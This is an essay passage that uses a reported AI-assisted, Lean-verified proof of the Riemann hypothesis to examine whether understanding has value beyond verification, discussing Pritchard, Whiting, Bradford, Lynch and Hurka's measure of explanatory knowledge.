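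Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that a second, independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the result depends and found no errors. Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. Mathlib's definition of the zeta function could in principle also be wrong, but people have read and used it for years. The online reference MathWorld already lists the hypothesis as proved.

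No human could have done this checking. At five seconds a line, which is too short to understand most lines, reading 17 million lines would take about 23,600 hours, or nearly twelve years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. Alpöge later called the code "full of garbage", though it compiles, as Business Standard reports in *Riemann puzzle*.

Alpöge does not claim to understand the whole argument, and writes in his note that he is presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He had steered Claude towards an analogy with a simpler problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. He includes a timeline of the discovery but warns that, where Claude was the expert, he is paraphrasing a summary "which might make zero sense". So he can explain some of the proof in his own words, as Hills's test of understanding requires, but can only pass on the rest.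 He intends to understand the argument, speak about it and write it up properly, and he expects others to simplify it a great deal.

### From code to explanation

The simplification took five days. On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released a rewritten proof with several colleagues and Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and an edition meant for readers has about 300,000. According to *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, on the Chinese technology site ITHome, Sernau expanded the nested definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for shortcuts in it, and then condensed it again. Some parts needed new arguments. Rubinstein checked the compact edition on 26 November, and six kernels accepted it.

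At five seconds a line, someone could read the compact edition in about 106 hours, or less than three working weeks. Length was therefore no longer the main obstacle, but nobody understood the proof much better than before. Sernau stressed that no mathematician had read the new version in full. Claude had written all the code and documentation, with direction and advice from people. An AI system can evidently shorten a proof more than two hundredfold without any person following it.

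People have learned more from the attempts to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language. Rubinstein's draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, runs to 265 pages. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it fully proves. *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, on the Czech site Root.cz, describes a version of his account in fifteen steps. A central idea is to construct mathematical objects that must be divisible by a very high power of some number but cannot be very large. In the simplest case of such a conflict, a whole number that is divisible by a million but smaller than a million can only be zero. The proof uses the same kind of conflict to limit how irregular the primes can be.

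Root.cz also mentions two accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, in which AI systems did much of the work and which people had not yet fully and independently reviewed. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* but said she had not derived one of the estimates it needs. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that no journal had published a complete readable account by December.

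Mathematicians knew from the start what the proof was for, and within a day they had excellent grounds for trusting it. Ten days later specialists had an outline of its strategy, but most of the detail was still missing. Their situation is closer to the milder opaque future, in which people know the general idea of what they depend on, than to the starkest one. The proof is also opaque only for now, and nothing suggests that humans are unable in principle to understand it.

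On 29 November Axiom Math, a company that builds AI systems for mathematics, announced that it had extended the method to a further class of zeta functions. When a student extends a method to new cases, her teacher can take that as good evidence that she understands it. But an AI system probably did most of this work, and if so, the extension is no evidence that any person understands the method better. The announcement also shows the limits of a Lean check. The new code compiles, but it relies on three extra axioms meant to restate known theorems, and people still had to confirm that they do so exactly.

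### A human proof that nobody has verified

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted another attempt on the hypothesis, an unfinished 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo. Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on it for almost twelve years without AI. Brian Conrad, his doctoral supervisor, called the proof credible and said it had no major gaps, according to a newspaper report quoted at length in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Masullo himself said the paper was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission or dissemination".

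About eight hours later Vakil added that several people had found problems in the argument using AI models. He took no position on whether the strategy was correct. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, in *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, reports that on page 522 Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. The problems were still unanswered at the time of that report, so his manuscript is a plan for a proof with much of the work done.

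Alpöge's proof is almost certainly correct, but its author can explain only some of it. Masullo can explain his own strategy, but nobody knows whether it works. If he repaired the manuscript and Lean verified it, this would add almost nothing to anyone's confidence that the hypothesis is true, yet many mathematicians would be delighted. Some of the delight would be about Masullo, and some about the wider family of functions that his method aims to cover. Any remaining delight would come from finally seeing why the hypothesis holds.

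### Two labels for two kinds of result

The Riemann proof came after a large batch of other results. In October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical work by a model it had not made public, an event mathematicians call "The Drop". The Next Web reported 722 manuscripts, while Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

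Heidari and Mohseni use this release to explain why a field should track verification and understanding separately. They call a finding *verified* if people have checked its correctness by methods the field accepts, such as replication or formal verification, and *understood* if it is verified and members of the field can also explain, defend and contest it. They side with Finnur Dellsén, who thinks science progresses when people understand more, so they count a verified finding only as potential progress. Some other philosophers think science progresses whenever it gains new knowledge. Heidari and Mohseni want every paper that reports an AI-found result to state whether any human can explain why it holds, and they want funders to pay people to work that out.

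Under one proposed standard, a formal proof counts as understood only if mathematicians can pick out its key ideas, criticise them, reproduce the argument without the machine, and extend its methods to new problems. By this standard the Riemann proof is verified but not understood, and reproducing it unaided is probably the requirement furthest from being met.

The labels are useful but rather coarse. The Riemann proof had the same label on 20 November, when almost nobody knew how it worked, and ten days later, when specialists had an outline. Masullo's manuscript fits none of them, because Heidari and Mohseni count only verified findings as understood. More informative labels would show which parts of an argument somebody can explain and which parts only a machine has checked. Rubinstein's guide comes close to this by listing what remains to be written up and marking what it takes from the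 Lean code.

Even honestly labelled results can leave a huge backlog of work for the people trying to understand them. If each of 700 results needed one specialist for six months, the whole release would take 350 years of work. Some of that work is useful quickly. Alpöge writes that he recognised one of OpenAI's arguments as a version of a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. His timeline begins with that method on 6 October, the date of OpenAI's announcement according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. If no one had understood OpenAI's argument, the Riemann proof might have come later or by another route.

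### The four-colour theorem and Thurston's reply

Mathematicians had a smaller version of this argument half a century earlier. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest one. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then showed, case by case, that if it did, it could be shrunk to a smaller map that also needs five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

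No person could check all the cases. Heidari and Mohseni recall that mathematicians therefore debated whether anyone had proved the theorem or had only shown it to be true. They came to accept the proof partly because people had designed the strategy and could understand both the strategy and the program. The result became more secure when one group cut the list to 633 arrangements in the 1990s and Georges Gonthier completed a formal verification of the entire proof in 2005. For decades, nobody found an argument that a person could follow from start to finish without a computer.

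Anyone who studies Appel and Haken's proof can explain why checking the list of cases is enough, though perhaps not why every case works out as it does. When Alpöge released his proof, people had every detail in machine-readable form but only a sketch of the plan. A mathematician can use the plan of a proof to ask, for example, whether it would also work for maps drawn on a doughnut, but cannot tell where to begin with only the certificate.

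William Thurston, a geometer who won the Fields Medal, discussed the four-colour dispute in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought people were uneasy mainly because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, not because they doubted it. He compared them to beginners who have a computer print the first ten thousand primes and then realise that they wanted understanding rather than a list of answers.

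In the 1970s Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, that other mathematicians began to leave the field. He understood his results, but his papers did not convey his way of thinking, and people assumed that little was left to do. When he moved to another area, he put much more effort into teaching others how he thought. A large number of correct results can therefore drive mathematicians out of a field even when a human produces them. But mathematicians could ask Thurston to explain his thinking. Alpöge can explain only some of the Riemann proof, and readers who ask Claude about the rest have to judge whether its explanation is a good one.

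### What people object to

Several complaints about the mathematics of 2026 are about credit, and fair rules could settle them without helping anyone understand the proofs. Masullo avoided AI partly because he feared that a model might use his ideas without acknowledgement. After OpenAI said it had solved another famous problem in September, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether the company had followed directions from his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denied it but later credited both men for concurrent work and offered to recognise their priority on a related problem, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has not decided what to do. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that its rules came from "a pre-AI era".

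Other complaints concern usefulness. The mathematician Terence Tao told an interviewer in March 2026 that people value the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need new mathematics, or a new link between distant subjects. *Understanding AI* reports that mathematicians hope to use the proof's ideas on other problems but cannot yet tell whether any will work there. The hundreds of theorems that assumed the hypothesis depend only on its truth, which verification has established. People can use any new methods in the proof only if they understand them. In the opaque future, however, AI systems would apply every method wherever it helped, so no theorem would go unproved because people failed to understand a method.

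Some remarks are harder to sort. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof without fully understanding it. He may have meant that authors should be able to answer questions about their work, partly so that errors are caught. He may also have been angry on behalf of Masullo, whose unfinished draft became public because of the announcement. According to International Business Times, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it.

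Maynard mentions two separate things, who found the proof and whether anyone understands it. If Claude had found a two-page proof that any number theorist could quickly understand, anyone still unsatisfied would be objecting to who found it. But if a person had written the 17 million lines and could explain none of them, the objection would be to the lack of understanding.

Thurston's beginners belong with the second group, since the printout gives them every answer they asked for. According to Heidari and Mohseni, the Leiden Declaration, a statement about AI in mathematics, also bases its norms on the value of understanding. Yates is happier than most about the new proof, and he suggests that producing mathematics may soon stop being the bottleneck. But he too defends mathematics as worth having for its own sake, as art is. He tells the story of a student who asked Euclid what he would gain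 by learning geometry. Euclid had a servant give three coins to the student, who evidently had to profit from everything he learned.

The story supports valuing understanding over certificates, because the student's complaint was about learning. Giving the young man a list of true theorems would not have met Euclid's demand. But the story doesn't show that Euclid was right. Most mathematicians chose the subject because they enjoy understanding things, so they may overvalue it, but they also know better than others what understanding is like.

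Within days of the verification, people were writing hundreds of pages to explain a theorem that hardly anyone doubted, which is some evidence that they value understanding for its own sake. They may also have hoped for new methods, a reputation or enjoyment. To test whether they value understanding apart from credit and use, one would have to tell them that AI systems had already drawn every further theorem from the proof and that nobody would ever know who had explained it. Many would probably stop, because the work is hard and their time is limited. But some would surely still want to read a good explanation by someone else, and neither credit nor use would explain that wish.

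Even so, someone could argue that a lack of understanding removes most of a proof's value but very little of a drug's. The Riemann hypothesis will not change many people's lives, as Yates admits, and most mathematicians already believed it. Apart from confirming the results that depended on it, they had little to gain from a proof except an explanation. A cancer drug treats patients whether or not anyone can explain how it works.

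## The argument that understanding is valuable because it is an achievement

If an explanation of the cancer drug will never help cure another patient, anyone who still thinks it is good for people to have one must say why. One answer is that understanding something is an accomplishment, more like climbing a mountain than owning a book. Heidari and Mohseni give this answer when they call understanding a cognitive achievement, a success in thinking that is due to one's own ability. Duncan Pritchard has done the most to develop this idea into an argument.

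### Pritchard's argument

Pritchard began by asking why most people think it better to know something than merely to be right about it, when a lucky guess is just as true. A popular answer is that someone who knows has reached the truth through her own ability and deserves the credit, as a skilled archer does for hitting the target. Pritchard objects that people often know things without deserving much credit. In an example he borrows from Jennifer Lackey, a visitor to Chicago asks a local where the Sears Tower is and gets the right answer. As Grimm (2011) explains in *The Value of Understanding*, Pritchard thinks that the visitor now knows where the tower is, but that the local deserves almost all the credit.

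Pritchard concludes that people who prize knowledge are really prizing cognitive achievement, which knowledge often involves and understanding always does. His argument, which Pritchard (2009) presented in *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value* and developed in a book a year later, has two premises:

1. Understanding why something is so is always a cognitive achievement.
2. Achievements have final value.

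It follows that understanding why something is so has final value.

To support the claim about achievements, Pritchard asks readers to imagine that they are about to attempt something. They can either merely succeed or succeed in a way that counts as an achievement, and the practical advantages and disadvantages are the same either way. He thinks they would prefer the achievement and would be right to. This is an isolation test because the two outcomes differ only in how the success comes about.

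Some successes that depend on ability are too slight to be valuable, such as looking out of the window at night and seeing that it is dark. Pritchard therefore uses a strong sense of achievement, in which the success must also involve either overcoming a significant obstacle or using significant ability. He thinks that understanding always meets this condition. People often have to struggle to fit the facts together, and an expert who understands a new result at a glance is using great ability.

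He also points to cases in which understanding and achievement are both missing. Suppose a father tells his small son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy knows why it burned down, but he doesn't understand why, because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. His father deserves the credit for his being right. The patient who hears that her cancer drug blocks a faulty protein is in much the same position.

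Pritchard also argues that understanding, like achievement, is compatible with a kind of luck that rules out knowledge. Suppose an archer shoots well in difficult weather and hits her target, unaware that invisible force fields protect every other target on the range. She was lucky to choose that one, but hitting it was still an achievement. Now suppose a man asks a fire officer why his house burned down, unaware that everyone else nearby in uniform is an impostor who would have given him a false answer. Pritchard thinks the man is too lucky to have knowledge, but that he understands why his house burned down.

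### Slugs, spilled milk and the fire chief

In *Epistemic Value and Achievement*, Daniel Whiting (2012) accepts for the sake of argument that achievements have final value, but denies that all understanding is an achievement. He imagines noticing that the lettuces in his garden are failing, and understanding why when he sees slugs eating the leaves. He also imagines seeing his son knock over a glass of milk, and so understanding why there is milk on the floor. He doesn't overcome an obstacle or use much ability in either case.

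If Pritchard replies that noticing slugs does take a significant level of ability, then seeing that it is dark outside would seem to take one too, and he wanted to exclude that. If he sets the standard higher, a good deal of everyday understanding falls below it.

Whiting also describes a case in which his son tells him that the lettuces are failing because slugs are eating them. Whiting understands at once, but his son made the discovery and put the facts together. Pritchard himself says that when an expert steadies a novice archer's arm and helps him aim, hitting the target is not the novice's achievement. By the same reasoning, Whiting's understanding is not his achievement.

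Whiting also explains why the case of the small boy and the wiring is misleading. The boy lacks background beliefs about electricity and fire. If he had them, the new fact might fit in without effort. He needs more information in order to understand, but it does not follow that getting it must be difficult.

One might reply that the listener still has to make sense of what he hears, and that this is his own doing. Grimm answers this in *The Nature and Value of Knowledge*, his review of the 2010 book. Suppose a fire chief tells a man that faulty wiring burned down his house. The man does the grasping, but the chief deserves the credit for the fact that the man grasped the true cause, because the man would have grasped a mistaken story about a stray cigarette just as readily. Grimm adds that if making sense of a story is enough for an achievement, conspiracy theorists have plenty of achievements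 too.

This matters for the understood future, where AI systems find the explanations. A medical student who learns why the drug works owes the truth of what she learns to the system that worked it out, as the man owes it to the fire chief, but she still grasps the explanation herself. A doctor in the opaque future could work just as hard to grasp an intricate theory that happens to be false. If grasping a theory is the achievement, both have achieved something, but if the achievement also includes finding the truth, the AI system did most of what the student achieved.

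Unlike the man whose house burned down, the student can work out for herself which patients the drug won't help and how a related drug would behave. She gets those answers right through her own ability, though the explanation she starts from came from elsewhere. So Pritchard's argument applies better to her than to someone who has only heard and followed a single explanation.

### One fact or a whole subject

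In *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, Carter and Gordon agree with Whiting that understanding why something is so can be easy. Somebody of ordinary ability can work out that a tumble-dryer stopped because it was unplugged, though it is much harder to work out why M-theory, a theory in physics, needs eleven dimensions when string theories need ten. Carter and Gordon therefore place the value in understanding whole subjects rather than single facts.

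People may understand the same fact to very different degrees. In another of Carter and Gordon's examples, a new fire officer called Forrest, who is not especially bright, looks at a burned house and sees that faulty wiring was the cause. His training covered this in the first few days. A leading expert on the chemistry of fire reaches the same conclusion after a team has studied the wiring and analysed photographs of the flames. Both understand why the house burned down, but Forrest can say almost nothing more than that faulty wiring causes fires, whereas the expert could answer many further questions.

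Carter and Gordon think the expert's understanding is more valuable because it rests on a rich understanding of a whole subject. A person with this kind of understanding grasps how a large body of facts fits together. She can say what would change if one of those facts were different, and she easily sees where new facts belong. Carter and Gordon hold that such understanding always has final value, and that understanding a single fact has final value only when it rests on this richer kind. They point out that people enjoy understanding broad subjects, admire those who understand many, and would rather understand a subject than know many separate facts about it.

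These observations support the view but don't prove it, because people also enjoy and admire things that have no value in themselves. The view also needs an explanation of why a subject's breadth matters. Someone might spend thirty years learning everything about one species of beetle, and it seems wrong to rank her below a person who understands a wider subject fairly well.

An oncologist in the opaque future could have a rich understanding of cancer and still be unable to fit any new drug into it. As such drugs took over more of medicine, her understanding would help her less in making sense of her daily work. On Carter and Gordon's view, she would lose something but keep much of what makes her understanding valuable.

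### Counting grass

Doubts about whether achievements always have final value usually start with trivial or wicked examples. Correctly counting the blades of grass on a large lawn involves overcoming an obstacle, and a well-planned genocide takes considerable ability. Pritchard accepts that such achievements may have negligible, no or negative value overall. According to Carter and Gordon, he claims only that achievements are valuable other things being equal.

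The qualification "other things being equal" can be read in two ways. Perhaps every achievement has some value, though the wickedness of a genocide outweighs it and the value of counting the grass on a lawn is tiny. Or perhaps an achievement has value only if the thing achieved was worth achieving. In that case, understanding a drug is a valuable achievement only if the drug is worth understanding, so the argument assumes what it was meant to prove. Pritchard therefore needs the first reading, on which even counting grass has some value of its own.

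His imagined choice between merely succeeding and achieving is also less convincing for some goals than for others. Few people would want to win a chess game because their opponent fell ill. But a father whose daughter is dangerously ill hardly cares whether his own skill or a stranger's cures her, and we might think less of him if he did. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman similarly thinks that people who mourn the loss of useful work are narcissistic if they regret the end of disease and need because they can no longer be heroes. A preference for achievement may therefore belong mainly to games and similar pursuits, which people take up partly for the challenge.

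Whiting also questions Pritchard's definition. He imagines the golfer Tiger Woods sinking his hundredth long putt in a row with a casual swing. The putt takes great skill, but Whiting doubts that this one putt is an achievement if Woods finds it effortless. The philosopher Gwen Bradford develops a similar view in her book *Achievement* (2015), where an achievement consists of a difficult process and a product that the process competently causes. "Competently" means roughly that the person has a good enough idea of how their actions bring the product about. Bradford takes difficulty to be a matter of effort, so the same task can be difficult for a beginner and easy for a master.

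Bradford explains why an achievement's value need not come from its product. A climber may spend two days reaching a summit where a cable car arrives every twenty minutes. Everyone at the top gets the same view, but only the climber has achieved something by getting there. Bradford thinks the value lies in exercising the will and reason, two capacities central to human beings. On this view, even counting blades of grass can have some value if it is hard enough.

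Bradford's requirement of competence makes it doubtful that Levent Alpöge achieved the proof, however hard he worked, because he did not follow much of what Claude did. He can take credit for steering Claude. If Alessandro Masullo never completes his own proof, his work will meet her condition of difficulty but will not have produced what he intended. He may still have achieved other things along the way.

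Bradford gives Pritchard a better reason to think that achievements have final value, but her account makes it harder for him to say that all understanding is an achievement. He counted an expert's quick insight as an achievement because it takes great ability. On Bradford's account it counts only if it takes effort, or perhaps as part of the long training that made it possible. The medical student who learns the drug's mechanism in an afternoon makes some effort, but perhaps not enough. If achievements can be easy, it is doubtful that they all have value, and if they require real effort, much of our understanding is not an achievement.

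### Reaching the summit and sitting on it

Whiting has a more general objection, which would apply even if nobody could understand anything without great effort. Whether a success is an achievement depends on how it came about. So achievement seems able to explain why it is good to *come* to understand something, but not why it is good to go on understanding it. Climbing Mount Everest is a great achievement, but sitting on the summit is not, even if climbing is the only way to get there.

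A defender might say that the cases differ, because someone can be on a summit without having climbed it, whereas understanding, if Pritchard is right, is by definition a success of one's own. Whiting replies with the example of a competition to make the world's largest rubber-band ball. Nobody can be the winner without having won, and winning may have been a valuable achievement, but he sees no value in still being the winner years later, beyond having once done something valuable. Where the later condition is valuable, its value may be of another kind. For example, graduating from a top university against the odds is an achievement, while being a graduate is useful for getting a job.

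This objection matters to the comparison of the two futures because people in the one with understanding would spend most of their lives having already understood things. A woman who learned at twenty why the drug works still understands it at sixty. If that is good for her at sixty, it doesn't seem to be because of the effort she made at twenty. Whiting doesn't claim that the objection is decisive. He still believes that understanding is valuable, but recommends looking elsewhere for the source of its value.

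The philosopher Michael Lynch argues in *Understanding and Coming to Understand* that the state of understanding is partly defined by how a person got into it. To understand something, a person must first come to understand it by actively grasping how things depend on each other. Lynch regards this as a creative act, in which the person combines other ideas in their imagination to reach one that is new to them and helps with the problem at hand. It feels to them as though they could not have had the idea a moment earlier. A child who suddenly sees why 0.150 is smaller than 0.5 is being creative in this sense, even though millions of children have seen it before.

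On this view, a teacher can give a pupil a theorem and the evidence that it is true, but not an understanding of why it is true. "Understanding can't be outsourced," Lynch writes. Similarly, an art teacher can show a pupil how to paint and suggest what to paint, but the pupil starts creating only when he goes beyond imitation. Lynch says that people value creativity for its own sake, and he thinks this helps explain why they value understanding for its own sake.

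Lynch seems to be right that nobody can grasp something for someone else. But it doesn't follow that grasping takes much effort or creativity. When Whiting's son explains the lettuces, Whiting grasps the explanation himself in about a second. Lynch allows that people can draw trivial conclusions from what they already understand without any new creative act, and he might count this as such a case. If so, some understanding why would involve no act of the kind he values.

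Imagine also that a surgeon could rearrange a sleeping woman's brain so that she woke up able to explain the cancer drug, say which patients it would fail and predict how similar drugs would behave. She would pass every part of Alison Hills's test, but by Lynch's definition she would not yet understand the drug, because no act of grasping produced her beliefs. Lynch could say that she comes to understand it when she first runs through the explanation in her mind. But if that is enough, the creative act is too slight to explain the value of everything she can now do.

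### Lessing's choice and the perfect tutor

In a theological pamphlet of 1778, the German playwright and critic Gotthold Ephraim Lessing imagined God offering him a choice. God holds all truth in his right hand and only the restless drive to seek it in his left, on the condition that the seeker will always be wrong. Lessing says he would humbly choose the left hand, because pure truth is for God alone. He thought that a person's worth lies in the honest effort to reach the truth, since the effort enlarges their powers, while possessing the truth makes people lazy and proud.

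Lessing's choice is a problem for anyone who defends the understood future by appealing to effort. Suppose every household there has an AI tutor that always gives each person the explanation that makes the next step obvious to them. The medical student can now learn how the drug works in ten enjoyable minutes instead of an afternoon of hard work, and she is just as capable afterwards. If the value lay in the effort, the tutor has removed most of it. In the opaque future, meanwhile, chemists may spend their whole lives trying to work out why the drug cures people, and always be wrong. They have very nearly what Lessing asked for, so someone who agreed with him might prefer the opaque future.

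A defender could reply that the student will use the time she saves to tackle something harder. If a drug used to take her forty hours of hard study and now takes ten minutes, she could learn 240 drugs in the same forty hours, or move on to questions that are hard even with the tutor's help. The chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had the best material researchers could prepare, and they still had to work at it. Good teaching therefore need not reduce the effort in people's lives. But people in the opaque future also have plenty of hard things to do, so this reply doesn't show that the understood future has an advantage.

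Lederman describes many such things in a world where machines do all the necessary work. Following the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, he expects people to find purpose in projects they choose for themselves, such as learning a piano piece or training for a marathon. Many of these projects are intellectual. People in the opaque future could study relativity, master chess or prove old theorems without help. They can also achieve something by thinking without understanding why something is so. Grimm points out that a detective who identifies a murderer after months of careful inquiry has a cognitive achievement, although she gains knowledge rather than understanding.

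So the isolation test should hold effort equal too. Suppose that people in both futures spend the same number of hours on difficult thinking, with the same determination and rate of success. The only difference is that in the understood future they spend some of those hours on drugs, power grids and flood defences, while in the opaque future they spend them all on chess, relativity and other things that people can understand. If the two futures now seem equally good, achievement gives no reason to prefer either. If the understood future still seems better, the reason must be something about understanding drugs and power grids in particular. It can't be the difficulty, because people in the opaque future have done equally difficult things.

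Pritchard's defenders might say that an achievement is more valuable when what is achieved matters more, so understanding the power grid that keeps one's children warm is more valuable than understanding a chess opening. This is plausible, but it means that some of the value of understanding the grid does not come from its being an achievement.

Comparing two students supports the same conclusion. One took ten years to understand a subject and the other, with a better teacher, took ten months, but they can now explain and predict exactly the same things. Many people would admire the first student more, but hardly anyone would think she understood the subject better, or would advise next year's students to do without the better teacher. Teachers sometimes make pupils struggle with a problem before explaining it, but usually because they expect the pupils to remember more and cope better alone.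 It would be odd for a teacher to withhold a clear explanation only to make her pupils' achievement greater.

The value that seems to be left is in having the understanding, however one came by it. Lederman reaches much the same view about discovery. As a child he thought that figuring something out was one of the best things a person could do, and he feared that machines would leave nothing to discover. He then imagined learning that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming did. He did not think this would make Fleming's life any worse. He concluded that being first matters less than what a discovery brings, which for him includes "the understanding itself", the discoverer's joy and the problems the discovery solves.

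Even so, Lederman shares the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter's fear that a gentle superintelligence might be as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. He says he is no star in human inquiry and cannot follow every detail of the stars' work, but he understands enough to feel part of a common effort. In a future run by superior machines, he would lose that feeling. His loss would have little to do with achievement, since other people achieved most of what he now understands.

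Pritchard has since given a reason for seeking understanding that does not depend on achievement. In *Understanding and veritism*, Pritchard (2024) argues that truth is the fundamental good of inquiry, and that someone who cares about truth in the right way will want to understand. Like the curious person in his example of the tides, they will keep inquiring after an expert has told them the correct answer.

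## Understanding as part of a good life and as contact with reality

Aristotle's *Metaphysics* opens with the claim that all human beings naturally desire to know. On this view, someone who keeps asking why after an expert has given her the right answer is acting on a natural desire. His evidence is that we enjoy using our senses, especially sight, even when we have no practical use for what we see. He then compares two kinds of healer. One has noticed that a remedy helped Callias, Socrates and many others when they had a certain illness. The other knows what these patients have in common and why the remedy helps them. Aristotle admits that the first may do just as well in practice, but he thinks the second is wiser. Doctors who relied on AI-built treatments that no one understands would be like the first healer, but with much better results.

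Aristotle also says that people began to look for this sort of knowledge only once they had nearly all the necessities and comforts of life, so they can't have wanted it for its usefulness. A society whose AI systems supply health and plenty has more of those comforts than any Greek city did. If he is right, its people would have more time than ever to look for explanations, but in the opaque future they would not get them.

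Aristotle's ethics is an early form of perfectionism, the theory that a life goes well when a person develops and uses well the capacities that make them what they are. Aristotle thought the most important of these was reason. Perfectionists can therefore value understanding without valuing effort, since someone who learns quickly uses reason at least as well as someone who struggles. In lectures at Oxford, Thomas Hurka (2024), a leading modern defender of perfectionism, calls knowledge a good that makes a life better apart from any pleasure it brings and whether or not anyone wants it.

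Perfectionists need to say why using these capacities is good for the person who has them. Kauppinen (2022), in *Epistemic Welfare Bads and Other Failures of Reason*, finds the traditional appeal to human nature weak, because modern biologists recognise no fixed human essence and someone could be an excellent example of a human being without having a life that is good for them. He appeals instead to the self, arguing that reason is part of each person's own nature because people become who they are partly by weighing what they see and want, while other animals mostly follow instinct. He also thinks that reasoning about the world fully succeeds only when a person can explain why things are so and how they fit together.

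This doesn't yet show that the opaque future is worse, because people there reason too. They study relativity, and their chemists propose one theory after another about the drugs. Von Kriegstein (2024) objects that one form of perfectionism gives too little weight to the difference between success and failure, and so cannot account for the value of knowledge, which requires success. Kauppinen avoids the objection by holding that people flourish when their capacities reach the goals they aim at. On his view, chemists who reason carefully for forty years and end up with false theories have flourished less than chemists who find the true one.

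But a frustrated chemist could take up another subject and succeed there. If studying the history of Rome would develop her reason as well as understanding the cancer drug would, perfectionism gives her no particular grounds to regret not understanding the drug. To explain what she would miss, we need a way to compare the things people can understand.

### Hurka's measure

In a second lecture, Hurka (2024) argues that Ross treated two kinds of generality as one when he ranked general principles above isolated facts. The first is how much of the world a truth covers. The laws of motion apply to every object at every time, whereas a fact about the blades of grass on a lawn applies to one lawn on one day. The second is how many other truths a person has used that truth to explain.

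Knowledge about a tiny subject can still connect many facts. Hurka was hiking north of Toronto when he came to a pond with turtles that university biologists were evidently studying. The biologists would have been able to connect a great many facts about it, such as how changes in the water's temperature affected each species. Similarly, a historian can connect many later events to a single battle that explains them.

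Hurka scores explanations in a deliberately crude way. Each truth a person knows is worth one point, plus one more for every other truth she uses it to explain. Someone who knows seven unconnected truths has seven points. If she uses one of them to explain the other six, that one is worth seven points and the total is 13. If she instead uses one to explain two others, and each of those to explain two more, the first explains all six others, directly or indirectly, and is worth seven. The next two are worth three each and the last four are worth one each, for a total of 17. She knows seven truths in every case, so the extra points come only from seeing how they are connected.

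He attaches no importance to the exact numbers and suggests several refinements. Explaining facts of different kinds should count for more than explaining similar ones, which is why Newton's single account of falling bodies and planets was such an advance. Precision should count too, so it is better to know that falling objects gain 9.8 metres per second of speed every second than to know that the figure is between 8 and 12. A false belief that fits the evidence still has some worth. If it is worth half as much as knowledge, a chemist in the opaque future who uses a well-supported but false theory to account for six facts gets 3.5 points for it, where a true theory would earn seven.

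A gap at the top of such a structure also leaves what lies below it intact. Mathematicians who knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true but could not follow the proof would lack only the truths that explain the hypothesis, and could still connect it to the hundreds of results that depend on it.

On Hurka's measure, the importance of a subject doesn't affect the value of understanding it. He rejects Aristotle's idea that the best knowledge must be about the best things, and he counts understanding car engines, a friend's personality or the popular music of the 1960s as valuable. A father's understanding of the drug that keeps his daughter alive is no more valuable in itself than another father's equally deep understanding of engines. Defenders of the understood future therefore can't use Hurka's measure to argue that understanding a power grid is better than understanding chess because people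 need power more than chess. They have to show that people in the opaque future miss something general.

### The controller and the missing law

Suppose an AI system designs an electronic controller that opens and closes the gates of a flood barrier. Engineers know what the controller does and the laws of electricity that govern every part of it. But its wiring is as strange as that of Thompson's evolved circuit, and nobody can explain how it produces the right signal.

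Suppose an engineer uses those laws to explain 1,000 facts about other devices. Counting the laws as a single item, they are worth 1,001 points and the facts are worth 1,000. Knowing that the controller works adds one more, for a total of 2,002. If someone now explained the wiring to her, she would gain one point for knowing it, one because it explains why the controller works, and one because she could use the laws to explain one more thing. Her total would be 2,005, so by never understanding the controller she loses three points, or about 0.15 per cent. The wiring is also narrow in Hurka's other sense, since it concerns one device in one place.

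Not knowing a general law is a much bigger loss. Suppose the AI systems discover a law about how the proteins in a living cell act together, and they use it to design a thousand drugs. A doctor in the opaque future knows that each drug works, which gives her 1,000 points. In the understood future she also knows the law and how it accounts for every drug. The law is worth 1,001 points, so her total is 2,001, about twice as much. The law also covers every cell that has ever lived, so it would probably explain things unrelated to drugs, such as why wounds heal or why some animals age slowly. By Hurka's refinement, that variety would make it even more valuable.

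One might object that small losses add up. A society could depend on a million controllers that no one understands, and at three points each its people would be missing three million points. Hurka could reply that truths should be sorted into kinds, and that each additional truth of the same kind may add less value than the last. After the first few hundred controllers, learning how another one is wired would teach an engineer hardly anything new.

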